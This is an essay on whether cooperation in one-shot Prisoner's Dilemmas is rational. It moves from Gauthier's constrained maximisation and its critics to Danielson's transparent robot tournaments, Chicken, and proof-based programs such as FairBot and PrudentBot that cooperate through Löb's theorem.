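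Gauthier thinks the values of *p*, *q* and *r* are an empirical matter, and later researchers have measured comparable thresholds in simulated populations. He expects cooperators to get better at reading others and at making themselves readable, because they have much to gain. That seems right, but straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to get better at disguising themselves. People also tend to open up to those they already trust, so recognition would come after cooperation and couldn't explain how cooperation began.

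### Whether people can be read at all

The economist Ken Binmore, who suggested the players with code numbers on their foreheads, doubts that real people carry any such sign. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) traces the idea that humans reliably signal their strategic dispositions through Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank back to Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. Game theorists call this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. Binmore's evidence against it is that any newspaper contains innumerable accounts of successful deceit.

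Those accounts show that *q* is above zero, which Gauthier never denied, but not that *p* is less than three times *q*. Binmore's experimental evidence is more troubling for Gauthier. Slightly more than half of all subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in experiments on paying for public goods, in which subjects play repeatedly against new opponents, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing, so most of them gave up whatever disposition they started with. Still, these subjects can't tell what sort of person they are playing, and Gauthier's formula also predicts that constraint won't benefit people in that position.

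Gauthier denies that an egoist should always merely pretend to be a cooperator, though he agrees that pretending can sometimes be the best policy. Other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or keeping it up may be too great a strain. In those cases, the best way to get the benefits of cooperation is to be a genuine cooperator.

### Whether a sincere disposition lasts

The sceptic raises the more difficult objection, asking why we should expect even a sincere person to follow through. MacIntosh presses it with a version of the dilemma in which one player moves second. Suppose you are that player, and the other has seen your sincere disposition and cooperated. You adopted the disposition because you expected to gain the most from it, and by the same reasoning you should now drop it. The other player could have foreseen this and would then have had no reason to cooperate.

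The disposition is useful only if you can't drop it, so everyone has good reason to want theirs to be permanent. MacIntosh grants this but denies that it makes the later act rational. A shopkeeper who fits a time lock to the safe has a good reason for doing so, but when the safe stays shut the next morning, the shopkeeper isn't choosing to keep it shut. MacIntosh offers Gauthier two ways of understanding the disposition:

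- It may be a mechanism, such as a habit, a hypnotic compulsion or a dead man's switch, that makes a person cooperate whatever they want at the time. The behaviour is then constrained, but it is hard to call it voluntary or rational.
- It may be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the extra unit from defecting. The behaviour is then voluntary and rational, but nothing constrains it, because cooperating is now what the person most wants to do.

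Gauthier wants the act of cooperating to be both voluntary and constrained, but neither reading allows both. MacIntosh recommends the preference reading, which would make it easy to believe that a cooperator will follow through. However, the players would no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma when they met each other, because each would rather cooperate than exploit.

### Gauthier's replies

Gauthier's boldest reply changes the theory of rational action. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier argues that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, as well as the one it is useful to believe. On this view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was best to have, so cooperating with another constrained maximiser is rational even though defecting would benefit the agent more.

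MacIntosh thinks this only moves the problem, because once the other player has cooperated, the straightforward disposition is the best one to have. If you can switch to it, the new theory justifies the defection that follows. In his lecture, Gauthier calls choosing conditional cooperation "the egoist's last act as an egoist", which rules out a later switch, but a sceptic will ask why it must be the last. If a person were unable to switch, that would explain why they cooperate but would not show that they ought to.

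Binmore also argued in 1993 that cooperating in the dilemma contradicts game theory. If a player's payoffs record what that player would choose in the game, someone who cooperates can't have had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, answers that payoffs should record what a person prefers when choosing alone, in surroundings that don't respond to the choice. This leaves open what that person should do when facing another player, so Gauthier can argue for cooperation without contradiction.

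Sugden also offers a reason for going through with cooperation that doesn't depend on being unable to change one's disposition. Two footballers must each go left or right without talking. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Their coach tells them both to go right. One of them objects that going right is better only if his team-mate does too, and that the coach has given his team-mate no more reason to go right than he has given him. The objection is sound if each player asks what he should do given what he expects of the other, but not if they ask what they should do together.

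Sugden calls this second way of thinking team reasoning, an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Hodgson, and regards constrained maximisation as a form of it. Gauthier used ordinary maximising for coordination games like the footballers' and constraint only for games like the dilemma. But the comparison helps him answer the sceptic. Someone who asks what both players should do gets the same answer before and after the other player has moved, so they would change their mind only if they started asking a different question.

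Gauthier eventually moved in much the same direction. According to *Rational Deliberation*, Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected papers, the late essays give up the claim that rational people maximise, which Gauthier came to call a "dogma". Instead, rational players should each do their part in an outcome that leaves them all better off than if everyone made their best reply. On this view, fully rational interaction can't result in an outcome where some people miss out on benefits they could have had without making others worse off. Cooperating in the dilemma is then rational as an act, and no earlier choice of disposition is needed to justify it.

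One of these essays compares morality with friendship. Only people who act for reasons of friendship can have its benefits, and someone who keeps checking whether loyalty is still in their interest isn't a friend. Similarly, the benefits of a moral life go to people who treat a promise as a reason in its own right.

The revision closes the gap between having the disposition and acting on it, but it is a weaker reply to the egoist Gauthier addressed in 1986. The original argument needed only the egoist's own premises. Now an egoist who can get 3 may ask why it should matter that 2 each is better for both players than 1 each, and Gauthier's later answer seems to be a statement of what rationality is. Hurley, however, admires the late essays and finds them the more significant part of Gauthier's work.

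### Agents that can't reconsider

A program that is fixed once its designer submits it never reaches the moment that MacIntosh describes. The designer chooses among programs as a straightforward maximiser would, and picks a constrained one because opponents will read it. When the program determines that its opponent will cooperate, its instructions make it cooperate too. Defecting would yield 3 instead of 2, but that affects the program's choice only if its code takes the difference into account.

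Such a program is a mechanism in MacIntosh's sense. That was a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that people can be moral freely and rationally. It isn't a problem for the program, because its opponent only needs to predict its move, voluntary or not.

The same goes for Franssen's criticism that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, and fails if the others are rational actors too. This is a severe restriction for a theory of morality among rational people, but the entrants in a program tournament are already rule-followers. Their designers are still rational actors, and the share of constrained programs depends on what all of them submit. If the programs are transparent and of Gauthier's two kinds, designers don't need to guess that share, because the constrained program earns at least as much at any value of *r*.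 If the programs sometimes misread each other, designers do need to guess it. With Howard's payoffs and *p* more than twice *q*, a large population of constrained programs and a large population of straightforward ones are each stable, and a designer does best to submit what most of the others submit.

An agent that can revise its own rules is harder to trust. A program might contain Gauthier's rule and a routine that, just before each move, switches to another rule if that would now earn more. This program is in effect a straightforward maximiser, because it will defect as soon as it is sure the opponent will cooperate. An opponent that can read the routine can work this out, but one that sees only Gauthier's rule sees a green beard, a visible marker that doesn't guarantee cooperation.

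Deliberation needn't lead to defection, though. The routine might leave the agent's disposition unchanged, because the agent prefers to cooperate with its own kind or asks what both players should do. An opponent could then rely on the agent to cooperate, but only after reading both its current disposition and how it revises its dispositions. A program's text can include all of this, but people often don't know these things about themselves, so they can't reveal them by sincerely promising to cooperate.

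## Danielson's robots and the reason for assuming transparency

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's argument into a tournament. The players in Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) are computer programs, or robots, that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both sides. Two robots meet once, and each can read and run the other's program before making a move. Danielson agrees with Gauthier that a rational agent can have reason to constrain itself. But the robot that does best is one that Gauthier called a "moral monster", and it outperforms Gauthier's own constrained maximiser.

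Danielson wrote the robots in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes the remark that Prolog goes "a remarkable way towards that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine".

### Four robots

Four of the robots carry most of the argument:

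- The unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone.
- The unconditional defector defects against everyone.
- The conditional cooperator is Gauthier's constrained maximiser as a program. It asks whether the other robot will cooperate if it cooperates itself. If so, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.
- The reciprocal cooperator also asks whether the other robot will defect if it defects. It cooperates only if the answer to both questions is yes.

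The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators with two merchants. The conditional cooperator sells at a fair price to any customer who pays it. The reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain, and overcharges the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports how these robots fare against each other. The table below shows their scores with Howard's payoffs. The last column gives each robot's total score from meeting one robot of each kind, including a copy of itself.

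| Payoff to | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

No robot scores higher than the reciprocal cooperator in any column. It outscores the conditional cooperator only in the first column, where it scores 3 against a robot that would have cooperated anyway. In a mixed population, its average lead over the conditional cooperator therefore equals the share of unconditional cooperators, so it is 0.2 if they are a fifth of the population and zero if there are none.

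The conditional cooperator falls behind the defector if unconditional cooperators outnumber the other cooperators combined. This can't happen to the reciprocal cooperator, because it also exploits unconditional cooperators and gets the same payoff of 3 from each.

### When each robot waits for the other's answer

The table does not show a problem with the cells where a robot plays another of its own kind. If two conditional cooperators each run the other's program, each simulation starts another, and neither robot ever reaches a move.

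Testing the opponent against a stand-in that cooperates unconditionally is a shortcut that works for two conditional cooperators, which both pass the test and cooperate. It fails for two reciprocal cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator exploits any unconditional cooperator, so each would see the other exploit the stand-in, take it for a defector, and end up with a payoff of 1. A robot could also cheat the test by cooperating with the stand-in and nobody else.

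Philipps reaches the same difficulty by sorting rules into levels, much as Nigel Howard did. The conditional cooperator can be one of the four rules that respond to an act, but the reciprocal cooperator has to be one of the sixteen that respond to those four rules. When the two meet, the reciprocal cooperator recognises a conditional rule and cooperates, and the conditional cooperator then cooperates too. Philipps thinks two conditional cooperators should also manage to cooperate, because either can safely go first and the other will follow. Two reciprocal cooperators can't cooperate, because whichever went first would be exploited.

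The point about going first is not quite right, because both robots move at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson avoided the problem by writing approximations of both robots that do cooperate with their own kind. Philipps credits him with a restricted form of a simple default, under which two players who follow the same rule cooperate when that rule doesn't settle what they do.

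To apply this default, a program has to detect that its opponent follows the same rule, as Howard's self-recogniser was built to do. Some of the self-recogniser's brittleness may therefore return, but only in pairings that would otherwise loop. Even with the default, some opponents still send Danielson's robots into endless loops, and a tournament's organiser has to exclude those opponents or decide what score a robot gets if it never moves. When the conditional cooperator does reach a move, it seems guaranteed to score at least 1.

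### Is the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster?

Gauthier objected to the 3 in the first column, because a robot that exploits the harmless may be clever but is an odd model of morality. Danielson devoted a chapter to this objection and answered it with an argument about populations.

As Philipps retells it, conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and so help sustain the defectors who exploit those unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors then disappear too because they have no one left to exploit.

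Replicator dynamics supports part of this argument. In a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 2, so selection does not limit the number of unconditional cooperators. If they drift up to 60 per cent, a newly arrived defector averages 2.2, and defectors begin to spread. This harms unconditional cooperators more than conditional ones. Once conditional cooperators outnumber unconditional ones, they earn more than the defectors, who then decline too. With these payoffs, conditional cooperators can therefore recover from an invasion without exploiting anyone. Reciprocal cooperators prevent the invasion, but they do so by exploiting unconditional cooperators, as defectors would.

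Philipps rejects the defence for a different reason. The farmer's policy sounds tolerable when it concerns rabbits, so Philipps applies it to people, where it means getting rid of the asylum seekers to leave the neo-Nazis with nobody to attack. A state that let pure reason bind it to such a policy would no longer be a moral entity. Philipps still takes Danielson's tournaments seriously, because people do argue like this in law and politics. Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury has a similar structure, with moneylenders as the pike that keep the carp alert.

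He also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is the more rational of the two. Max Weber pointed out that American department stores greatly helped capitalism by selling at the lowest feasible price, which left no reason to bargain. The motives were originally religious and moral, but the practice was a great commercial success, partly because it saved the time spent bargaining.

### When testing has a price

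Bargaining lets a seller find out what kind of customer they have. So far, Danielson's robots have learned about each other in a similar way without being charged for it. Danielson devotes a chapter to information and its costs, and even a small charge for each question changes the ranking of strategies.

Suppose each question lowers the asker's payoff by 0.1 in Howard's units. A conditional cooperator asks one question per meeting. A reciprocal cooperator asks a second question if the first answer is yes. The unconditional robots ask no questions.

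| Nearly everyone is | Each of them earns | A newcomer that earns more |
|---|---|---|
| A reciprocal cooperator | 1.8 | Conditional cooperator, 1.9 |
| A conditional cooperator | 1.9 | Unconditional cooperator, 2 |
| An unconditional cooperator | 2 | Unconditional defector, 3 |
| An unconditional defector | 1 | None |

Each kind of cooperator is outcompeted by one that checks less. When every robot cooperates conditionally, checking never finds a defector, so robots that cooperate without checking do better. As they spread, defection eventually becomes advantageous. A reciprocal cooperator could also invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but it earns 2.8, which is less than a defector earns.

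Cooperation is harder to restore once defectors have taken over. If testing doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, a few reciprocal cooperators can spread among defectors, as Howard's self-recognisers can. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.1, a lone reciprocal cooperator earns 0.9 while the defectors around it earn 1, and reciprocal cooperators must make up more than a ninth of the population before they do better than defectors. Danielson's result therefore depends on testing reducing payoffs only slightly, as well as on agents being allowed to read each other's code.

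### Chicken

Philipps thinks Danielson is right to insist that Chicken matters as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Philipps takes a more useful example from the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward. Two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm is coming. If both work on the dike, it holds and neither loses much time. If only one works, it still holds, but that farmer loses far more time and the other gains some. If neither works, both lose their farms to the sea.

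Swapping the two lowest payoffs in Howard's table produces the game of Chicken. Mutual cooperation still gives 2 each and a lone defector still gets 3, but a lone cooperator now gets 1 and mutual defection gives 0 each.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player wins cooperation by making a credible promise, and a threat to defect only makes the other player defect too. In Chicken, a credible threat works very well, because the best reply to certain defection is to cooperate. Philipps uses the term "bully" for a player who defects against those who will cooperate and cooperates with those who will defect. Bullying would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it succeeds in Chicken until two bullies meet and each waits to see what the other will do.

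A cleverer bully also reads its opponent's rule. It exploits unconditional cooperators and simple bullies, cooperates with conditional cooperators, and gives way to unconditional defectors. Philipps notes that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator behaves the same way, except that it does not give way to unconditional defectors.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who refuses to cooperate with a defector earns 1 instead of 0. In Chicken the same refusal earns 0 instead of 1, so a reciprocal cooperator loses a point by punishing a defector. If everyone gives way, though, defectors thrive. When clever bullies cooperate with each other, as the default rule would have them do, a defector that arrives among them earns 3 a game while they earn 2. Defectors then spread until they make up half the population, at which point everyone averages 1.5. A population of reciprocal cooperators keeps defectors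 out, but each member would do better by giving way whenever it meets a defector.

So at least one rival now does better than Danielson's robot against some opponent. Philipps finds fewer strategies in Chicken that are both moral and rational, and suggests that the law may have more reason to intervene in such situations.

### Why anyone would stipulate transparency

Letting the programs read each other was a design choice, since Axelrod's programs could cooperate without it. The reason for transparency is that in ordinary life several things can make cooperation beneficial, and they usually occur together. If an honest trader prospers, we can't tell from her success how much her honesty contributed. Her customers may have come back because they wanted more of her goods or because others spoke well of her, or she may only have seemed honest.

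A single meeting between open programs removes these other explanations. A robot can't be rewarded in a later game, impress an audience, or pass for something it isn't. If two robots face the same opponents and differ only in their rule, any difference in their scores must come from the rule. In the table of four robots, for example, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators differ only in what they do to unconditional cooperators, and the conditional cooperator scores one point less because it doesn't exploit them.

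Danielson was especially strict about repetition. He spent most of a weekend trying to devise a strategy to defeat Tit for Tat, and failed. But he regards its success as selfishness with good timing, because it gives something up today to get more tomorrow. Philipps gives the example of some large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth at a fixed place but would eat the same cleaners anywhere else. The predator spares them because of the place, and its disposition towards small fish is no gentler than before. In a related 2002 commentary, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Danielson argues that cooperation reduces to a problem of self-control only in repeated dilemmas against players who reciprocate.

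Some theorists reply that few real-life encounters are truly unrepeated. *Rational Choice for Machines* suggests they say so because they think rational agents couldn't cooperate in such encounters, and quotes Danielson's answer that "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them".

Failure in a transparent world should also be informative. When a cooperative principle does badly among strangers, we can always blame their failure to recognise its sincerity. We can't explain the failure of Danielson's unconditional cooperator that way, because it comes last even though every opponent sees exactly what it is.

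This argument needs a qualification, however. Reciprocal cooperators exploit the unconditional cooperator because they can see that it would never retaliate. If they could tell only that it cooperates with cooperators, they couldn't distinguish it from a conditional cooperator, and it might earn 2 from each of them instead of 0. A principle that fails under transparency may therefore still be defensible, but only on the grounds that it depends on privacy.

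### What the tournaments leave out

People who want to cooperate struggle mainly to find out whom to trust, and Danielson's robots avoid this problem because they can read each other's dispositions. That is a fair objection to treating the scores as a prediction about people. Gauthier's calculation already shows how quickly the advantage of constraint disappears when agents misread each other. The objection has less force against using the tournament to compare principles, just as a drug trial isn't worthless because its patients took their pills more reliably than most people do.

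The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, which shares its title with Danielson's book, separates moral engineering from moral science. Engineers want programs that behave well, and the programs' methods needn't resemble ours, just as a chess computer's don't. Scientists have to test their models on people. The entry cites Peter Kollock, who tested the idea that people cooperate because they see a dilemma as a gentler game in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does. This idea is close to MacIntosh's suggestion that the cooperative disposition is a new preference. Danielson's robots are engineering under the entry's distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as advice to a player.

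Readers may also miss assumptions built into a simulation's code. Philipps says that Danielson's programs run but that nobody can grasp them intuitively, which is partly why he offers his own tables of rules.

A harder problem is that the ranking depends on which entrants somebody chooses. Without unconditional cooperators, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators tie, and other entrants can reverse their order. Philipps describes a censorious rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. A conditional cooperator earns 2 from a censor, but a reciprocal cooperator earns only 1. The reciprocal cooperator then leads only if unconditional cooperators outnumber censors. Censors would need protection to survive, since every defector exploits them, but the tournament's rules allow them. The Open-Strategy Dictator Game of 2026 directly measures this kind of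 dependence on the entrants.

Nigel Howard could compare a rule with every alternative on its level, but Danielson has no complete list of alternatives because any program may enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this makes the criteria of success vague, and observes only that some programs do well against a wide variety of opponents. A better test is to enter every possible machine up to some level of complexity and let them compete, an approach the entry credits to Ken Binmore.

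Philipps suggests breeding the entrants instead. Write each rule as a string of moves, one for each kind of opponent, then cut two strings and swap their ends. Against a cooperator and a defector in turn, the unconditional cooperator's string is CC and the unconditional defector's is DD. Swapping their second halves gives CD, which is Gauthier's rule, and DC, which is the bully's. One level up there are four kinds of opponent:

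| Rule | Always cooperates | Imitates | Does the opposite | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's | C | C | D | D |
| Bully's | D | D | C | C |
| Bully's first move, then Gauthier's | D | C | D | D |

The bottom row is the reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's robot, which turns out to be a cross between Gauthier's robot and a bully. Breeding gives the designer less discretion over which robots enter, but someone still has to choose the game. *Rational Choice for Machines* suggests trying dilemmas with several cooperative outcomes, where the players must settle on one before they can cooperate.

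### Whether a high score justifies a principle

Even a perfect tournament would show only that a rule is useful to the agent who follows it. Most people mean more than that when they call a rule good. They may think that loyalty and honesty are part of a good life, whether or not they are useful. The robots' payoffs also measure every benefit on a single scale, and the robots have no friends or families to whom they might have special obligations.

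Danielson answers that he is addressing someone who doesn't yet accept any moral reasons. *Rational Choice for Machines* explains that such a person matters because, if the only reasons to be moral are themselves moral, we still don't know whether someone who ignores them is acting irrationally. Danielson therefore starts from the hardest case for cooperation and makes his robots self-interested, though he doesn't claim that people are like this. He also leaves aside why anyone should be rational, because he thinks an argument has to start somewhere.

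This is a reasonable defence of the project, but it requires giving up any claim that the score measures moral worth. If the score did measure moral worth, Gauthier's objection to the reciprocal cooperator would make no sense, since nobody could call the highest scorer a monster. Danielson argued with Gauthier over what the robot would do to a society rather than simply pointing to its score. Philipps draws what seems the right conclusion, that we should judge rules by moral ideas that don't come from the simulation, and then use the simulation to check that the rules we favour are robust enough to survive.

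### Lower expectations

In his early work, Danielson expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, including cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, Binmore in 1994 and the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1996 expected less. They held that a workable moral norm has to be an equilibrium of the game people are actually playing. Repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, and Tit for Tat belongs to only some of them. The task is then to explain how a society selects one norm from many, and there may be no best principle to find.

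Danielson's results fit this more modest view. Robots that can read each other are playing a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma, one in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium alongside cooperation. The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as its rivals in every pairing, which gives a designer a reason to choose it, but evolution stops favouring it over the conditional cooperator once the unconditional cooperators are gone.

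Ten years after the book, Danielson had become more cautious too. The economists Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocity can survive evolutionary pressure, and conjectured that fewer would survive competition with each other. Danielson tested this conjecture in *Competition among cooperators* (2002), using simulated populations that played a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but didn't guarantee it. Some populations raced for the "moral high ground", and others went through unstable cycles of changing preferences. When Danielson gave the agents mechanisms for reciprocating, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators lived by exploiting others, as the winning robot of 1992 had done.

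## Programs that cooperate only when they find a proof

Howard's self-recogniser cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and Danielson's robots can simulate each other for ever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems with programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. We can prove something about a calculation without carrying it out, just as we know that the product of two even numbers is even without multiplying them.

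### FairBot

The simplest of these programs is FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It applies to programs because the text of a program in any programming language can be turned into a number, and a claim about what the program does then becomes a claim about numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so FairBot can go through all possible strings of characters in order and check whether each one is a proof of the claim it needs. We assume for now that FairBot has unlimited time, so it defects only if no proof exists. FairBot's text also has to refer to itself, which Howard's quotation trick allows.

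FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and soundness guarantees that the opponent then does so. This holds however the opponent works, so no program can score 3 against FairBot.

FairBot can still exploit its opponent. If the opponent cooperates but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it will, FairBot defects and gets 3.

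### How two FairBots come to cooperate

It is much harder to see that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists who faced this question, including Critch, all got it wrong at first.

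The two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It needs two pieces of notation, which Levine takes care to separate:

- PA ⊢ *φ* means that Peano Arithmetic proves the statement *φ*. This is something we say about the system from outside.
- □*φ* is a sentence of arithmetic which says that some number encodes a proof of *φ*. The system can use this sentence in its own proofs.

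Löb's theorem is then:

if PA ⊢ (□*φ* → *φ*), then PA ⊢ *φ*.

In words, if the system can prove that *φ* would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove *φ* itself.

Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*" only when it can also prove *φ* outright, even though we'd like to say this of every statement. Let *φ* be "0 = 1". If Peano Arithmetic proved "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove "0 = 1", which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

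The FairBots' code supplies this implication. Call them FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, and suppose different people wrote them. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of *A*, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of *B*. Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the two programs, so it proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
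2. If *A* and *B* are both provable, then both are true: (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each: □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 combine into □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
5. Step 4 is what Löb's theorem requires, so Peano Arithmetic proves *A* ∧ *B*.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

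The five steps may still feel like a trick because they rely so heavily on the theorem. The theorem's proof shows how they avoid the regress. Let *C* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Logicians can construct a self-referential sentence *Ψ* that means "if *Ψ* is provable, then *C*".

Suppose *Ψ* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *Ψ* is provable. From *Ψ* and the fact that *Ψ* is provable, it can derive *C*. There is then a proof that both FairBots cooperate, which makes them cooperate, so *C* is true. We have shown that if *Ψ* is provable, then *C* is true. This is what *Ψ* states, so we have proved *Ψ*. Since *Ψ* is provable, *C* is true.

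This argument uses only one fact about each FairBot, which is that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The argument doesn't need to follow one FairBot's search into the other's, as a simulation would, so it avoids the simulation's endless loop.

Two imitators could consistently either both cooperate or both defect, because each cooperates if the other cooperates. FairBot cooperates if the other *provably* cooperates, and Barasz and colleagues show that rules of this kind always determine a single outcome when they meet. For two FairBots, that outcome is mutual cooperation, because each acts on proofs of cooperation.

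The argument doesn't depend on the FairBots having the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as each can prove everything in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument. One FairBot might wrongly assume that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and it would still cooperate with a FairBot that assumes the opposite. But because its axiom is false, it would no longer be guaranteed against exploitation.

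### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. PrudentBot adds a test to prevent this:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

DefectBot is the program that always defects, and PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. An unconditional cooperator cooperates even with DefectBot, so no sound system can prove that it defects against DefectBot. It therefore fails the new test, and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cannot be exploited, because it keeps the earlier test. When playing each other and the two unconditional programs, FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same payoffs as Danielson's conditional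 and reciprocal cooperators.

PrudentBot could use Peano Arithmetic alone and still defect against the unconditional cooperator, but it needs the stronger system to cooperate with FairBot and with its own copies. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so to prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic easily proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would be a contradiction. Ruling one out therefore amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could never prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot.

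PA+1 includes the missing fact as an axiom, so FairBot passes that test. PrudentBot then needs only a proof that FairBot cooperates with it, and Löb's theorem shows that one exists, as it did for two FairBots. The same reasoning shows that two PrudentBots cooperate.

This arrangement resembles Nigel Howard's levels, but each PrudentBot uses both systems, so the two players don't have to be on different levels and can be exactly alike.

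Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program needs a test involving a third program to cooperate with FairBot but defect against an unconditional cooperator. Without one, its choice depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's move against it. If it cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. An unconditional cooperator provably does too, so its test gives the same result for both and it has to cooperate with both.

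PrudentBot is open to Gauthier's objection that exploiting the harmless is monstrous. Barasz and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start a larger outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks they should repay the virus by spreading it. We "defect" against many things like this without feeling guilty.

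The example works because we don't care about viruses. Barasz and colleagues grant that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different payoffs and wouldn't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This doesn't answer Philipps's objection, which was about people, who matter even when they would never retaliate.

PrudentBot is not the best possible program either, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everybody else. Barasz and colleagues describe a less blatant case called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot but cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. They don't expect such a program to arise naturally, and they consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, but they leave open whether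 anyone can make that judgement precise.

### Searches that have to stop

FairBot can't run on a real computer, because it would have to finish an infinite search before it could defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their programs as formulas and working out the results by logic. Critch instead limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. A limit on the number of lines wouldn't work, because a single line might be too long for any computer to store.

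Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot:

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
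        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect

CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "opponent defects against CupodBot(k)":
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate
```

The limit on proof length can change the result. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot finds no proof that DefectBot defects, because no such proof is that short, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

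Because the proof system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, and CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates. For large enough proof-search limits, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot seems nicer.

Critch and colleagues put the DupocBot question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After discussing it in small groups for five minutes, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Most of them imagined a proof that DupocBot proves that DupocBot proves something, and so on, which couldn't fit within any limit. Others tried to work up from smaller limits, as one might in a repeated game, but DupocBot's move depends only on proofs about programs with its own limit.

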